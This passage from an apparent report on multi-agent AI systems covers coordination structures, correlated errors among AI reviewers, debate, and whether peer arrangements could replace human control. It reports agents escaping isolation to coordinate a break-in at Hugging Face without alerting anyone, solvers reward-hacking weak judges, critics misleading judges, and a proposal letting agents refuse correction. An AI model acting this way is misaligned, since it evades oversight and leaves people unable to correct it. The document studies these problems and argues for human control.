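The controller and the peers each did better in five of the six tests when the task was split, often by more than ten points. Once the task was split, the gap between them was under seven points in every test but one. So in most of these tests, dividing the work mattered more than whether a controller or peers then did it. Peng and colleagues warn that mixing the two regimes may not have caused the gains.

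Splitting the tasks also changed how the system combined the answers, so the division of work may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment used one fairly small model, and most of the tests were short questions rather than long projects. It also doesn't show that agents can do without a coordinator, because a coordinator had to split the tasks and combine the results.

### Can agents design their own organization?

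In all the work described so far, people chose the basic structure. Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches management, argues in *The Dot and the Swarm* that they may no longer need to. He had predicted that people would have to organize agents as carefully as they build a company, and he now says he was wrong.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, changed his mind. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. In September 2026, thousands of agents proved that it can, after 88 hours and about 2.7 million messages. According to Mollick, OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once, and its coding agent Codex passed the best ideas between groups. Within the groups, the agents exchanged ideas without anyone telling them how.

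The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is a good example of thousands of agents working with very little structure, but they had an excellent verifier available. The paper includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A group of that size trying to write a good housing policy would have no such check.

In Mollick's other example, he asked Codex to think of topics for his newsletter, and it started three agents to help. When he described three teams in a few sentences (one to generate ideas, one to do research and one to react as readers), it started thirteen. Codex organized the other agents, so it was a coordinator that nobody had to design. With newer models, people may not need to plan a team in detail, but the team may still need a coordinator.

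Two months later, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) showed in *The New Science of Managing Agents* that human design could still make a large difference. They gave 23 of the hardest problems from a set of research-level mathematics questions to GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more recent model than those in Kim and colleagues' study. Agents working independently solved 8 problems (35 percent), a team of four solved 13 (57 percent), and an organization with separate phases solved 18 (78 percent). The sample was small, so each of these gains amounts to five problems.

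Agents who share their ideas early tend to settle on one approach and stay with it. The phased organization addresses this weakness of close collaboration by making the agents explore alternatives, then having a team check each promising answer. Koçak and her colleagues found the same trade-off between close collaboration and exploration in a simulation of learning groups. Lattimer and colleagues took their ideas from research on human management, though they don't expect all of it to apply to agents. One difference is that a developer can rewind a failed meeting between agents and run it again with a different agenda, which a manager can't do with people.

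Lattimer and colleagues also had ten agents work either as one group or as several separate teams. Choosing the better structure improved results by up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task. This doesn't contradict Mollick, because the study's main comparison was with independent agents and a simple team, not with agents that had designed their own organization. It suggests that a badly chosen structure leaves much of a capable model's ability unused.

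### When structure helps

Williamson's theory predicts that a boss will be most useful when work is interdependent and hard to divide. The results for AI agents fit this prediction poorly. Of the tasks that Kim and colleagues used, the Minecraft plans come closest to that description, and on them teams with a coordinator did slightly worse than peers and far worse than a single agent. Human organizations can seldom give a whole job of this kind to one person, because it is too much work, but a developer can often give it to one agent and avoid the need for coordination.

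A team is worth considering when the job is too large for one agent or has parts that can proceed separately. If those parts are easy to see and a test can check each of them, peers can choose their own tasks, and an orchestrator will add more overhead than value. The compiler project was like this until it reached the kernel. A planner, whether an agent or a person, becomes useful when the parts aren't obvious, or when some are so hard that every agent leaves them to the others. The evidence for planners comes mostly from Cursor's experience and Carlini's own intervention, so it is weaker than the evidence that a poor division of work wastes a team's effort.

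Cursor got better results after removing the agent that had the power to reject finished work, and the managers in Agachan and colleagues' experiment made reports slightly worse by using that power. Rejection should help when the reviewer has a reliable test for mistakes, but the agents can often run that test themselves before handing in their work, as Carlini's did.

### Good results and easy oversight

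These studies and projects judged agents mainly by their answers, programs and reports. Human oversight also depends on whether people can follow what a team of agents is doing, and a structure that produces better results may make the team harder to follow.

In the Navier–Stokes project, checking the result was much easier than checking how the agents reached it. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 7,500 hours, or more than ten months without sleep, to read the 2.7 million messages the agents wrote in less than four days. OpenAI could check the proof because a computer can verify it without a record of how the agents found it. If the agents had been changing a bank's software, how they did it would also have mattered, because they could have copied customers' data while writing a program that passed every test.

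Even a good verifier checks only what somebody thought to test. Carlini's agents couldn't produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on one type of processor, so their compiler used GCC for that stage. Someone who checked only whether Linux started would have thought the new compiler did everything. Carlini, who used to break into companies' systems to test their security, wrote that he felt uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

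Agents can also organize themselves well for a purpose nobody approved. Pappu and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents that should have been working in isolation turned a shared store of software into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and one issued hundreds of assignments. Hundreds of the agents later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and their better coordination made them more dangerous.

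An orchestrator gives people one agent to question and one place to intervene, but oversight depends at least as much on what a team records. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, peer teams and teams with a powerful manager both wrote their work on a shared board, so a person could have followed either kind equally easily. An orchestrator that summarizes the work for people makes a large team easier to follow, but they will see only what it includes.

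## Can AI agents check each other reliably?

No person could read all the messages behind the Navier–Stokes proof, but other AI agents could. The obvious way to check work that people can't follow is therefore to have agents review it for each other. Sah and Stiglitz's calculations suggest that a few extra reviewers would catch most mistakes, provided they judge independently. It is doubtful that AI agents would, because they may be copies of one model or have learned from much the same text.

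### When ten reviewers count as two

Correlation measures how closely two reviewers' errors go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose two reviewers are each wrong in 20 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4 percent. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong in 12 percent, so when one is wrong, there is a 60 percent chance that the other is wrong too.

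Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent judgments a correlated group is worth. Suppose that n reviewers are equally reliable and that every pair has the same correlation, r. Squaring the sum of their errors gives n terms for the reviewers' own errors and n(n−1) terms for the pairs, each of which is on average r times as large. The variance of their average error is therefore 1 + (n−1)r times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of reviewers:

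n / (1 + (n−1)r)

If the correlation between reviewers is 0.5, ten reviewers are worth about 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 2. With a correlation of r, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, however many reviewers there are. Lowering the correlation helps much more than adding reviewers, since ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6 independent ones.

Real reviewers aren't equally reliable or equally correlated, so researchers put the average correlation into the formula. This seems to make little difference. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) got 2.18 effective votes from the formula and 2.16 from a method that doesn't assume equal correlations. A more serious limitation is that the formula measures how much the average judgment varies, not how often a majority vote is right. It also doesn't account for errors that are the same in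 every case. If all the reviewers score everything one point too high, averaging their scores won't correct this, even if their other errors are independent.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

The broadest evidence comes from public leaderboards, which test many models on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. The study also found strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated how well résumés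 fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people taking the same exam would agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. But that can't explain all of the agreement between models. A Google model and one from the software company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

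Later studies directly measured the correlation that the formula needs, which is different from agreement on wrong answers. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. By the same formula, groups of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, although this comparison favours people because their majority view defined the right answers.

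Larger panels do little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on similar tasks and found that they were still worth only about two. The same panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 when measured by how closely its mix of answers matched people's, so a panel's effective size depends on the measure used.

However, two leading models can sometimes fail in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, although several other models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. The Claude and Gemini result comes from a small sample of 62 tasks.

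### Do stronger models share more of their errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company or were similar in size. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models when they asked models to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Five small open models were right 66 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for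 three Gemini models.

The strong models were still much better reviewers. Their majority vote was right in 93 percent of cases, compared with 70.5 percent for the five small models. Strong models make fewer errors, but a second strong model is less likely to catch the errors they do make.

Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and every strong model is right, the models all appear to make the same error. Suppose two models are each marked wrong in 8 percent of all cases, but the key is at fault in 3 percent of all cases. Even if the models' real errors were independent, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.36. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) contains a case in which four models all calculated an energy per mole and the key gave it per gram.

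Other shared errors are clearly real. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult medical cases, and all seven failed 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed 74 percent of the time, modestly more than the 67 percent expected if their failures had been independent. But no system expressed any doubt about a case it went on to fail, so a doctor who consulted all seven about that hip would have had no warning.

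The table compares several panels, including those from *SynthAVE* (2026), in which AI judges checked product descriptions for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared three older models' forecasts on 568 questions. The effective number for the forecasters comes from putting their correlation into the formula.

| Panel | Reviewers | Average correlation | Effective number |
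|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Judges of product descriptions (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be worth about 1.9 to 2.5.

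### Agents that give in to a majority

The models in these panels judged separately, but agents that can see each other's answers may also copy one another, which would make their errors more alike.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models by giving each a question along with the answers of seven supposed peers, who all chose the same wrong option. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 16.7 percent when the peers were described as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they were described as members of another. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect.

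People give in more often than this, but a single dissenter helps them resist. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. But when a model faced a wrong majority from its own group, a correct ally from that group made almost no difference, and a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4 percent. An honest objector may therefore do less good among agents than among people. Asking the models to reason before answering helped more, cutting conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 percent when the peers had no group labels.

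Discussion makes the problem worse when all the reviewers are copies of one model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about a scientific topic and others a false one, then had them discuss a related question in panels of three. When the panel had to reach a consensus, copies in the minority changed their answer 54 percent of the time, and copies in the majority did so 5 percent of the time. The discussion reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 percent, whereas simply counting votes gave 54 percent accuracy.

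Minority judges who were wrong corrected themselves more often in panels that mixed models from different companies. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The mixed panels also gave their judges different personas, which may explain some of the difference. Because the experimenters planted the false beliefs, these results are better evidence about how errors spread than about how often they occur.

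Conformity can also matter outside experiments. Soffer and colleagues cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which no agent alerted a human and the agents had started calling themselves "the swarm".

### Agents that favour their own relatives

An agent may also judge work that resembles its own too leniently. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may rank its own answers highly because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight models showed this bias. Hiding the names did not prevent the bias, and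 revealing them reduced it slightly.

Models also favour answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families judge pairs of answers, but never their own. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity seems to explain much of this, since the measured effect shrank by 61 percent when Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge.

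Not every test finds such a bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed data in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. A model's preference for its own text over other models' text was about two percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. But all five liked model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. This is a harder problem for peer checking, because an operator can avoid self-preference by choosing a reviewer from another model family, but that won't remove a taste that all the models share.

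Shared mistakes can look like favouritism too. If a reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent it is checking, it will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially those from the same company as the judge.

### Two debaters and a judge

Reviewers that share a blind spot may do better if one of them has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, which would let a judge supervise systems more capable than itself.

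The debaters are peers who check each other, and neither can overrule the other, but the judge decides the outcome. When a developer uses the verdicts to train the debaters, the judge also decides which behaviour the training rewards. Debate therefore leaves the judge less to work out alone, but it still needs a judge.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who knew little about the scientific topics being debated. Reading a debate raised their accuracy on two-way choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, didn't help. Their accuracy started below 50 percent because the study deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. The improvement is substantial, but 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

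The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. With no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a copy of that model criticized the solution or agreed with it if it found no fault, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a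 critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are easy to test before relying on a critic. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn what fools its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell even as its rewards rose. Adding a critic that gained whatever reward the solver lost kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3 percent.

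This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Human judges also have weaknesses that debaters could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people read debates in which one debater's argument played on a common bias, and they sided with that debater in 62 percent of 196 written verdicts. They tended to judge more accurately when they relied on physical evidence. That is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' results, in which debate worked when the judge checked what it was told.

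### What makes another reviewer worth having

A second reviewer can still be useful when its errors are correlated with the first's. In the earlier example of a two-step approval, a second independent check cut the share of bad proposals that passed from 30 percent to 9 percent. If the reviewers' errors on bad proposals had a correlation of 0.5, the second check would cut it to 19.5 percent, which is worthwhile if the check takes almost no resources.

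AI checks often cost much less than human ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score 2,000 answers for $77.81, or about four cents an answer, and estimated that people would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. AI reviewers can also work through the night and read every change to a program, where people could only sample a few. But they can be inconsistent. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study reversed their verdict in 55 percent of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. Because AI checks are cheap, an operator can afford to run every comparison in both orders. Yang and colleagues also reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average by having models compare answers on separate qualities instead of giving an overall verdict.

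The easiest ways to make reviewers different don't seem to work. Kohli reworded the instructions and varied how randomly the models chose their words, but the effective number hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but slightly increased the correlation of errors in Kohli's study. Choosing another company's model helps in some cases but not others. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models.

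Mixing strong and weak models has worked better. Hossain and colleagues' six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent reviewers, and adding the five small ones doubled this to 3.8. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the leading models alone. But on the first set, the three strongest models on their own were right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel. Adding weak reviewers makes a panel more varied but not necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues increased both variety and accuracy by replacing at most two members of a panel, usually taking out a strong model that duplicated another. This made the panels 25 to 56 percent more diverse by their measure and up to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

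Differences in information can also help. Elasky and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judge, but it helped less when the judge could read the passage too. An agent that has run a program or looked up the original source can therefore add information that another reading of the same report can't. The evidence for differences in incentives comes mainly from Kenton and colleagues, who used the same model as solver and critic but gave the two roles opposite goals.

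Checking whether any of these differences has worked requires knowing the right answers. A panel's agreement can't reveal an error that all its members share, and in *LLMs as a Jury* four models agreed on a wrong answer to 2 to 3 percent of problems. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing a panel on a small set of trusted examples first. In Kohli's study, about 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number. People could prepare that many for most kinds of work, but they would need new ones whenever the work or the models changed.

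## Could peer arrangements replace human control of AI?

A panel of AI reviewers normally works under a person, who decides which agents review which work and can ignore the panel's verdict or switch the panel off. A more ambitious idea is to let AI agents and people govern AI systems together as equals, with nobody above them.

Replacing human control with peer arrangements is different from adding peer checks. If a bank makes its traders review each other's deals, it has added peer checks, but its risk officer can still close a trader's account. It would replace control with peers only if it dismissed the risk officer and let the traders settle everything by vote. Most published proposals for AI are closer to the first arrangement, with humans keeping control, even when they use the language of societies and constitutions.

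### Courts and auditors for AI agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the usual way of aligning AI with human wishes can't scale to billions of agents. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. If agents had similar roles with rules attached, an institution could depend less on the character of any one agent.

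A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Private AI systems could check the government's in turn. Evans and colleagues write that people would remain "in the loop", sharing the roles with agents. But a person can be in the loop as a juror or a client without the power to halt the proceedings, and Evans and colleagues don't specify whether an auditing agent could overrule the system it audits, or who could stop an agent.

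Their models for these institutions also contain a good deal of hierarchy. Higher courts overrule lower ones, and officers enforce the judgments. The branches of the US government check each other, but voters can dismiss a president or a member of Congress. In the essay that Evans and colleagues cite on checks and balances, James Madison called the government's dependence on the people the "primary control" and the checks between branches "auxiliary precautions". Read that way, the proposal would keep human control and add peer checks beneath it.

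### A market with an off switch

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first emerge from a network of less capable agents that trade skills. Testing each agent separately would then miss it, so they propose having agents work in a "sandbox", a controlled market with few, closely watched connections to the outside world.

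Suppose a company wants an agent to rewrite its payroll software. To enter the market, the agent needs a digital identity in a central register, linked to a verified legal owner. It must also post a bond if mistakes on the job would be serious. The agent can pass parts of the work to others, and any agent it creates must have the same link to an owner. An AI judge compares the finished work with the contract and releases or withholds payment. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent was malicious or negligent, the bond goes to the injured party or an insurance fund.

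Prices would do some of a manager's work, such as keeping a shared database tidy, without anyone having to give the agents orders. An agent would pay a high fee to add information if 95 percent of it repeated what was already there, because clutter makes the database worse for everyone else. It would pay little to add useful new information.

These agents would coordinate largely as peers, but with a hierarchy above them. Authorized overseers could stop any agent, along with the jobs it had passed to others. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent groups of trained people to be able to intervene. They would also let some automated systems stop agents, because people may react too slowly.

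It is doubtful that people could supervise such a market. In an earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and others accept that real-time human oversight will often be impossible because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. If 1,000 agents each requested one approval an hour, and each request took two minutes to check, the market would need 34 people working without a break. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. Human overseers would therefore depend heavily on rules set in advance and on other AI systems to flag what they should check.

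### Consensus with nobody on top

A proposal called recursive alignment would remove humans' final say over AI. Its supporters want to train AI systems to reconcile the goals of everyone affected without favoring anyone, including the developer. Agents would continually test each other and withhold trust and resources from any that tried to dominate. If agents ran the power grid, for instance, they could cut off a data center whose AI was trying to seize control. An agent could refuse a harmful order from its own developer, because final authority would belong to all living things rather than a company's board. Even a majority could act only to stop others from taking over, not to impose its own will.

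The idea addresses a real weakness of human control, which determines whose orders an AI follows but not whether those orders are good. Two perfectly obedient AI systems can still do terrible damage if their owners are at war with each other.

But the agents can't consult every living thing, so in practice they would have to work out what the consensus was. An agent that got this wrong in good faith would have a principled reason to refuse correction. The incentives also work only once cooperative agents hold most of the power, because until then an agent might gain more by defecting. Supporters acknowledge that getting started is a problem, but hope that cooperation will spread by itself once enough agents practise it. They base this hope on an analogy with evolution and have no experimental evidence for it.

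| Proposal | Who may overrule whom | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions for agents (Evans and colleagues) | AI systems from different institutions check each other; people fill some of the roles | Not specified |
| A controlled market (Tomašev and colleagues) | Market rules bind every agent, and overseers can intervene against any of them | Authorized people and some automated systems |
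| Recursive alignment | Any agent may refuse a harmful order; no group may rule the others | Other agents, acting together |

### What peers could offer

The most persuasive argument for peer arrangements is that a single controller is a single point of failure. If one office can redirect every agent, anyone who bribes, hacks or takes over that office gains control of them all. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this danger in their own proposal. Somebody has to run its register and monitoring systems, and powerful people or the agents themselves might capture those systems.

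But people can divide the power to stop agents among themselves without giving any of it to the agents. Suppose three groups of human overseers each fail to notice a dangerous agent 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one group can stop the agent, it will keep running only 0.1 percent of the time. If all three have to agree, it will keep running 27 percent of the time. Letting any group act alone produces more false alarms. If each group wrongly stops 5 percent of harmless agents, together they will stop about 14 percent. That may be acceptable if agents are easy to restart, and Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to have a procedure for restarting them.

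Peers could also represent more people's values than one company does. A software company's board has no special insight into how a hospital should balance a patient's privacy against a family's worries. Evans and colleagues want governments to have AI systems with explicit values, such as equity and due process, to check the systems that businesses use. But an agent that speaks for a hospital's nurses represents them only as long as they can correct or replace it. The argument therefore supports having many agents that answer to different groups of people, but it does little to justify agents that answer to nobody.

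An AI agent can also have knowledge that no overseer has. Hayek's "man on the spot", who knows the local circumstances, may now be an agent that has read every record in a warehouse. Evans and colleagues ridicule the idea of the US Securities and Exchange Commission hiring business school graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted trading platforms that collude. The commission probably needs its own AI systems, but it doesn't need to give them a vote on whether to prosecute. A patient can refuse an operation despite knowing far less than the surgeon. Similarly, an agent's superior knowledge is a reason to let it make more decisions, but not a reason to make those decisions irreversible.

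### The case for keeping people above AI

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Any breach counts as a failure, which is meant to discourage models from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

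The draft also covers groups of agents. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that any agent that a model delegates work to must follow limits at least as strict as the model's own and must shut down when ordered. Without such a rule, an operator could stop one agent while the others it had started kept running. Models are also forbidden from colluding to escape human oversight. Microsoft plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide model development from 2027.

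Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the July break-in at Hugging Face "a warning shot". He also opposes giving AI systems rights, arguing in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that doing so "will make the AI containment and alignment challenge even harder". BNN Bloomberg notes that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, by contrast, describes the company as "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. This disagreement doesn't settle who should be in charge, because even if an AI system can suffer, people may owe it consideration without owing it an equal vote. Adults, for example, make most decisions for young children, who have moral status.

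OpenAI leaves more to its models' judgment but also keeps people above them. On 29 October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to cope with situations their instructions don't cover "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The new version still ranks OpenAI above the businesses that build on its models, and those businesses above users, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also adds a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop a model, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

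The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec line by line and found them similar in both philosophy and practice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI also acknowledged that its current models don't fully follow the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report. People therefore still need to be able to stop models, even when a written principle says that models should accept being stopped.

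People can stay in charge without making every decision themselves, but it is hard to say how much they can safely hand over. An AI that decides every housing benefit application in a country is doing part of the work of government, even if each decision is routine. It matters most that people can still find out how the AI decides, change the rules and take the job back.

The best reason for keeping people in control of AI is that developers can't yet reliably predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested. This holds even if people are no wiser than AI. A human right to stop a model will cause some delays and foolish interventions if the model is trustworthy, but it may prevent permanent harm if the model isn't. The case for that right could be weaker once developers get better at verifying what models are trying to do, or in jobs where stopping an agent is itself dangerous,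 such as balancing a power grid.

None of this determines which people should be in charge. Microsoft's models would have to accept correction from authorized people, but somebody still has to decide who is authorized. Critics of company control have a strong point here, but it supports making companies answer to more people and doesn't by itself justify making AI systems the equals of their overseers.

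### Do agents meet the conditions that human peers rely on?

Human peers can restrain each other partly because people have roughly similar abilities, keep the same identity for life, dislike punishment, think for themselves to some extent and can usually walk away. Nobody had to design these traits into people, and AI agents differ from people on every one of them.

AI agents differ from human peers most visibly in ability. In the hunter-gatherer bands that Boehm described, nobody was strong enough to hold out against all the others, and even the strongest man had to sleep. An agent doesn't sleep, may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and can change overnight when its developer updates the model. The difference in speed is even larger. A council member who needs ten minutes to study a motion can get through 48 in an eight-hour day, while a few agents could draft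 thousands. People would soon be voting on motions they hadn't read or, like most members of DAOs, not voting at all. Limits on motions and computing power would help. Tomašev and colleagues want to stop any agent, owner or group from accumulating an outsized share of computing power, but somebody would have to measure each share and enforce the limit.

Identity is a harder problem to fix. The farmers of Valencia could remember who had stolen water because the same families stayed on the same canal. But the owner of an AI agent with a bad record can delete it and start an identical one with a clean record. An agent can also keep its name and good reputation after its developer has replaced the underlying model. If an agent with a bad record splits into two, both copies presumably deserve the record, but only someone who knows about the split can assign it to them. The central register would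 deal with much of this by linking every agent to a legal owner, which makes the owner rather than the agent the party with a lasting identity.

The same is true of sanctions. Valencia's small fines worked among neighbours, but an agent has no neighbours to face, and shutting down one copy leaves the others running. A large enough bond can still deter the agent's owner. Suppose an owner could make $10,000 by letting an agent cheat, with a one-in-four chance of being caught and losing both the profit and the bond. Cheating pays on average unless the bond is at least $30,000, because the owner keeps the profit three times for every time they lose the bond. Retraining could change the agent itself, but usually only the developer can do that. The effective sanctions therefore fall on people or require someone with authority over the agent.

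Independent judgment is also scarce, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. This is a particular problem for Tomašev and colleagues, who rely on several layers of protection and say that these will be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Several layers use AI judges or overseers, and if these run on similar models, one persuasive piece of false evidence could mislead all of them. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that copies of one model may coordinate better because their aims differ less, but that for the same reason they are less useful as checks on each other.

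Human peers, such as Linux's developers, have some protection against bad treatment because they can leave. Agents lack this protection because they run on machines that somebody else controls, and the proposed sandbox is partly meant to keep them from getting out. Confining them is sensible, since an agent that could move itself elsewhere could also escape every sanction, but agents and people would then not be members on the same terms. People might lose their freedom to leave too, because residents can't easily resign from an arrangement that runs their town's only water supply.

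### A council of five people and five agents

Human groups can also give each member one vote because nobody can quickly create more adults to vote. Suppose five people and five agents, each agent belonging to a different company, run a town's water supply. Each member has one vote, a motion needs more than half the votes, and any agent that joins gets a seat. One company wants permission for its factory to take more water, and the other nine members oppose it. If the company adds nine agents that vote its way, the motion passes 10 to 9.

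The company starts nine more copies of its agent, turning its 9–1 defeat into a 10–9 victory without changing anyone's mind. People's share of the votes falls from 50 to 26 percent, although they keep all their seats.

Requiring a larger majority only increases the number of copies the company needs. To win a share *q* of the votes against nine opponents, it needs 9*q*/(1 − *q*) votes, including the original agent's. That is 18 votes for a two-thirds majority and 81 for a nine-tenths majority.

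| Rule | What the company needs to pass its motion | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 9 copies | Copies decide the result |
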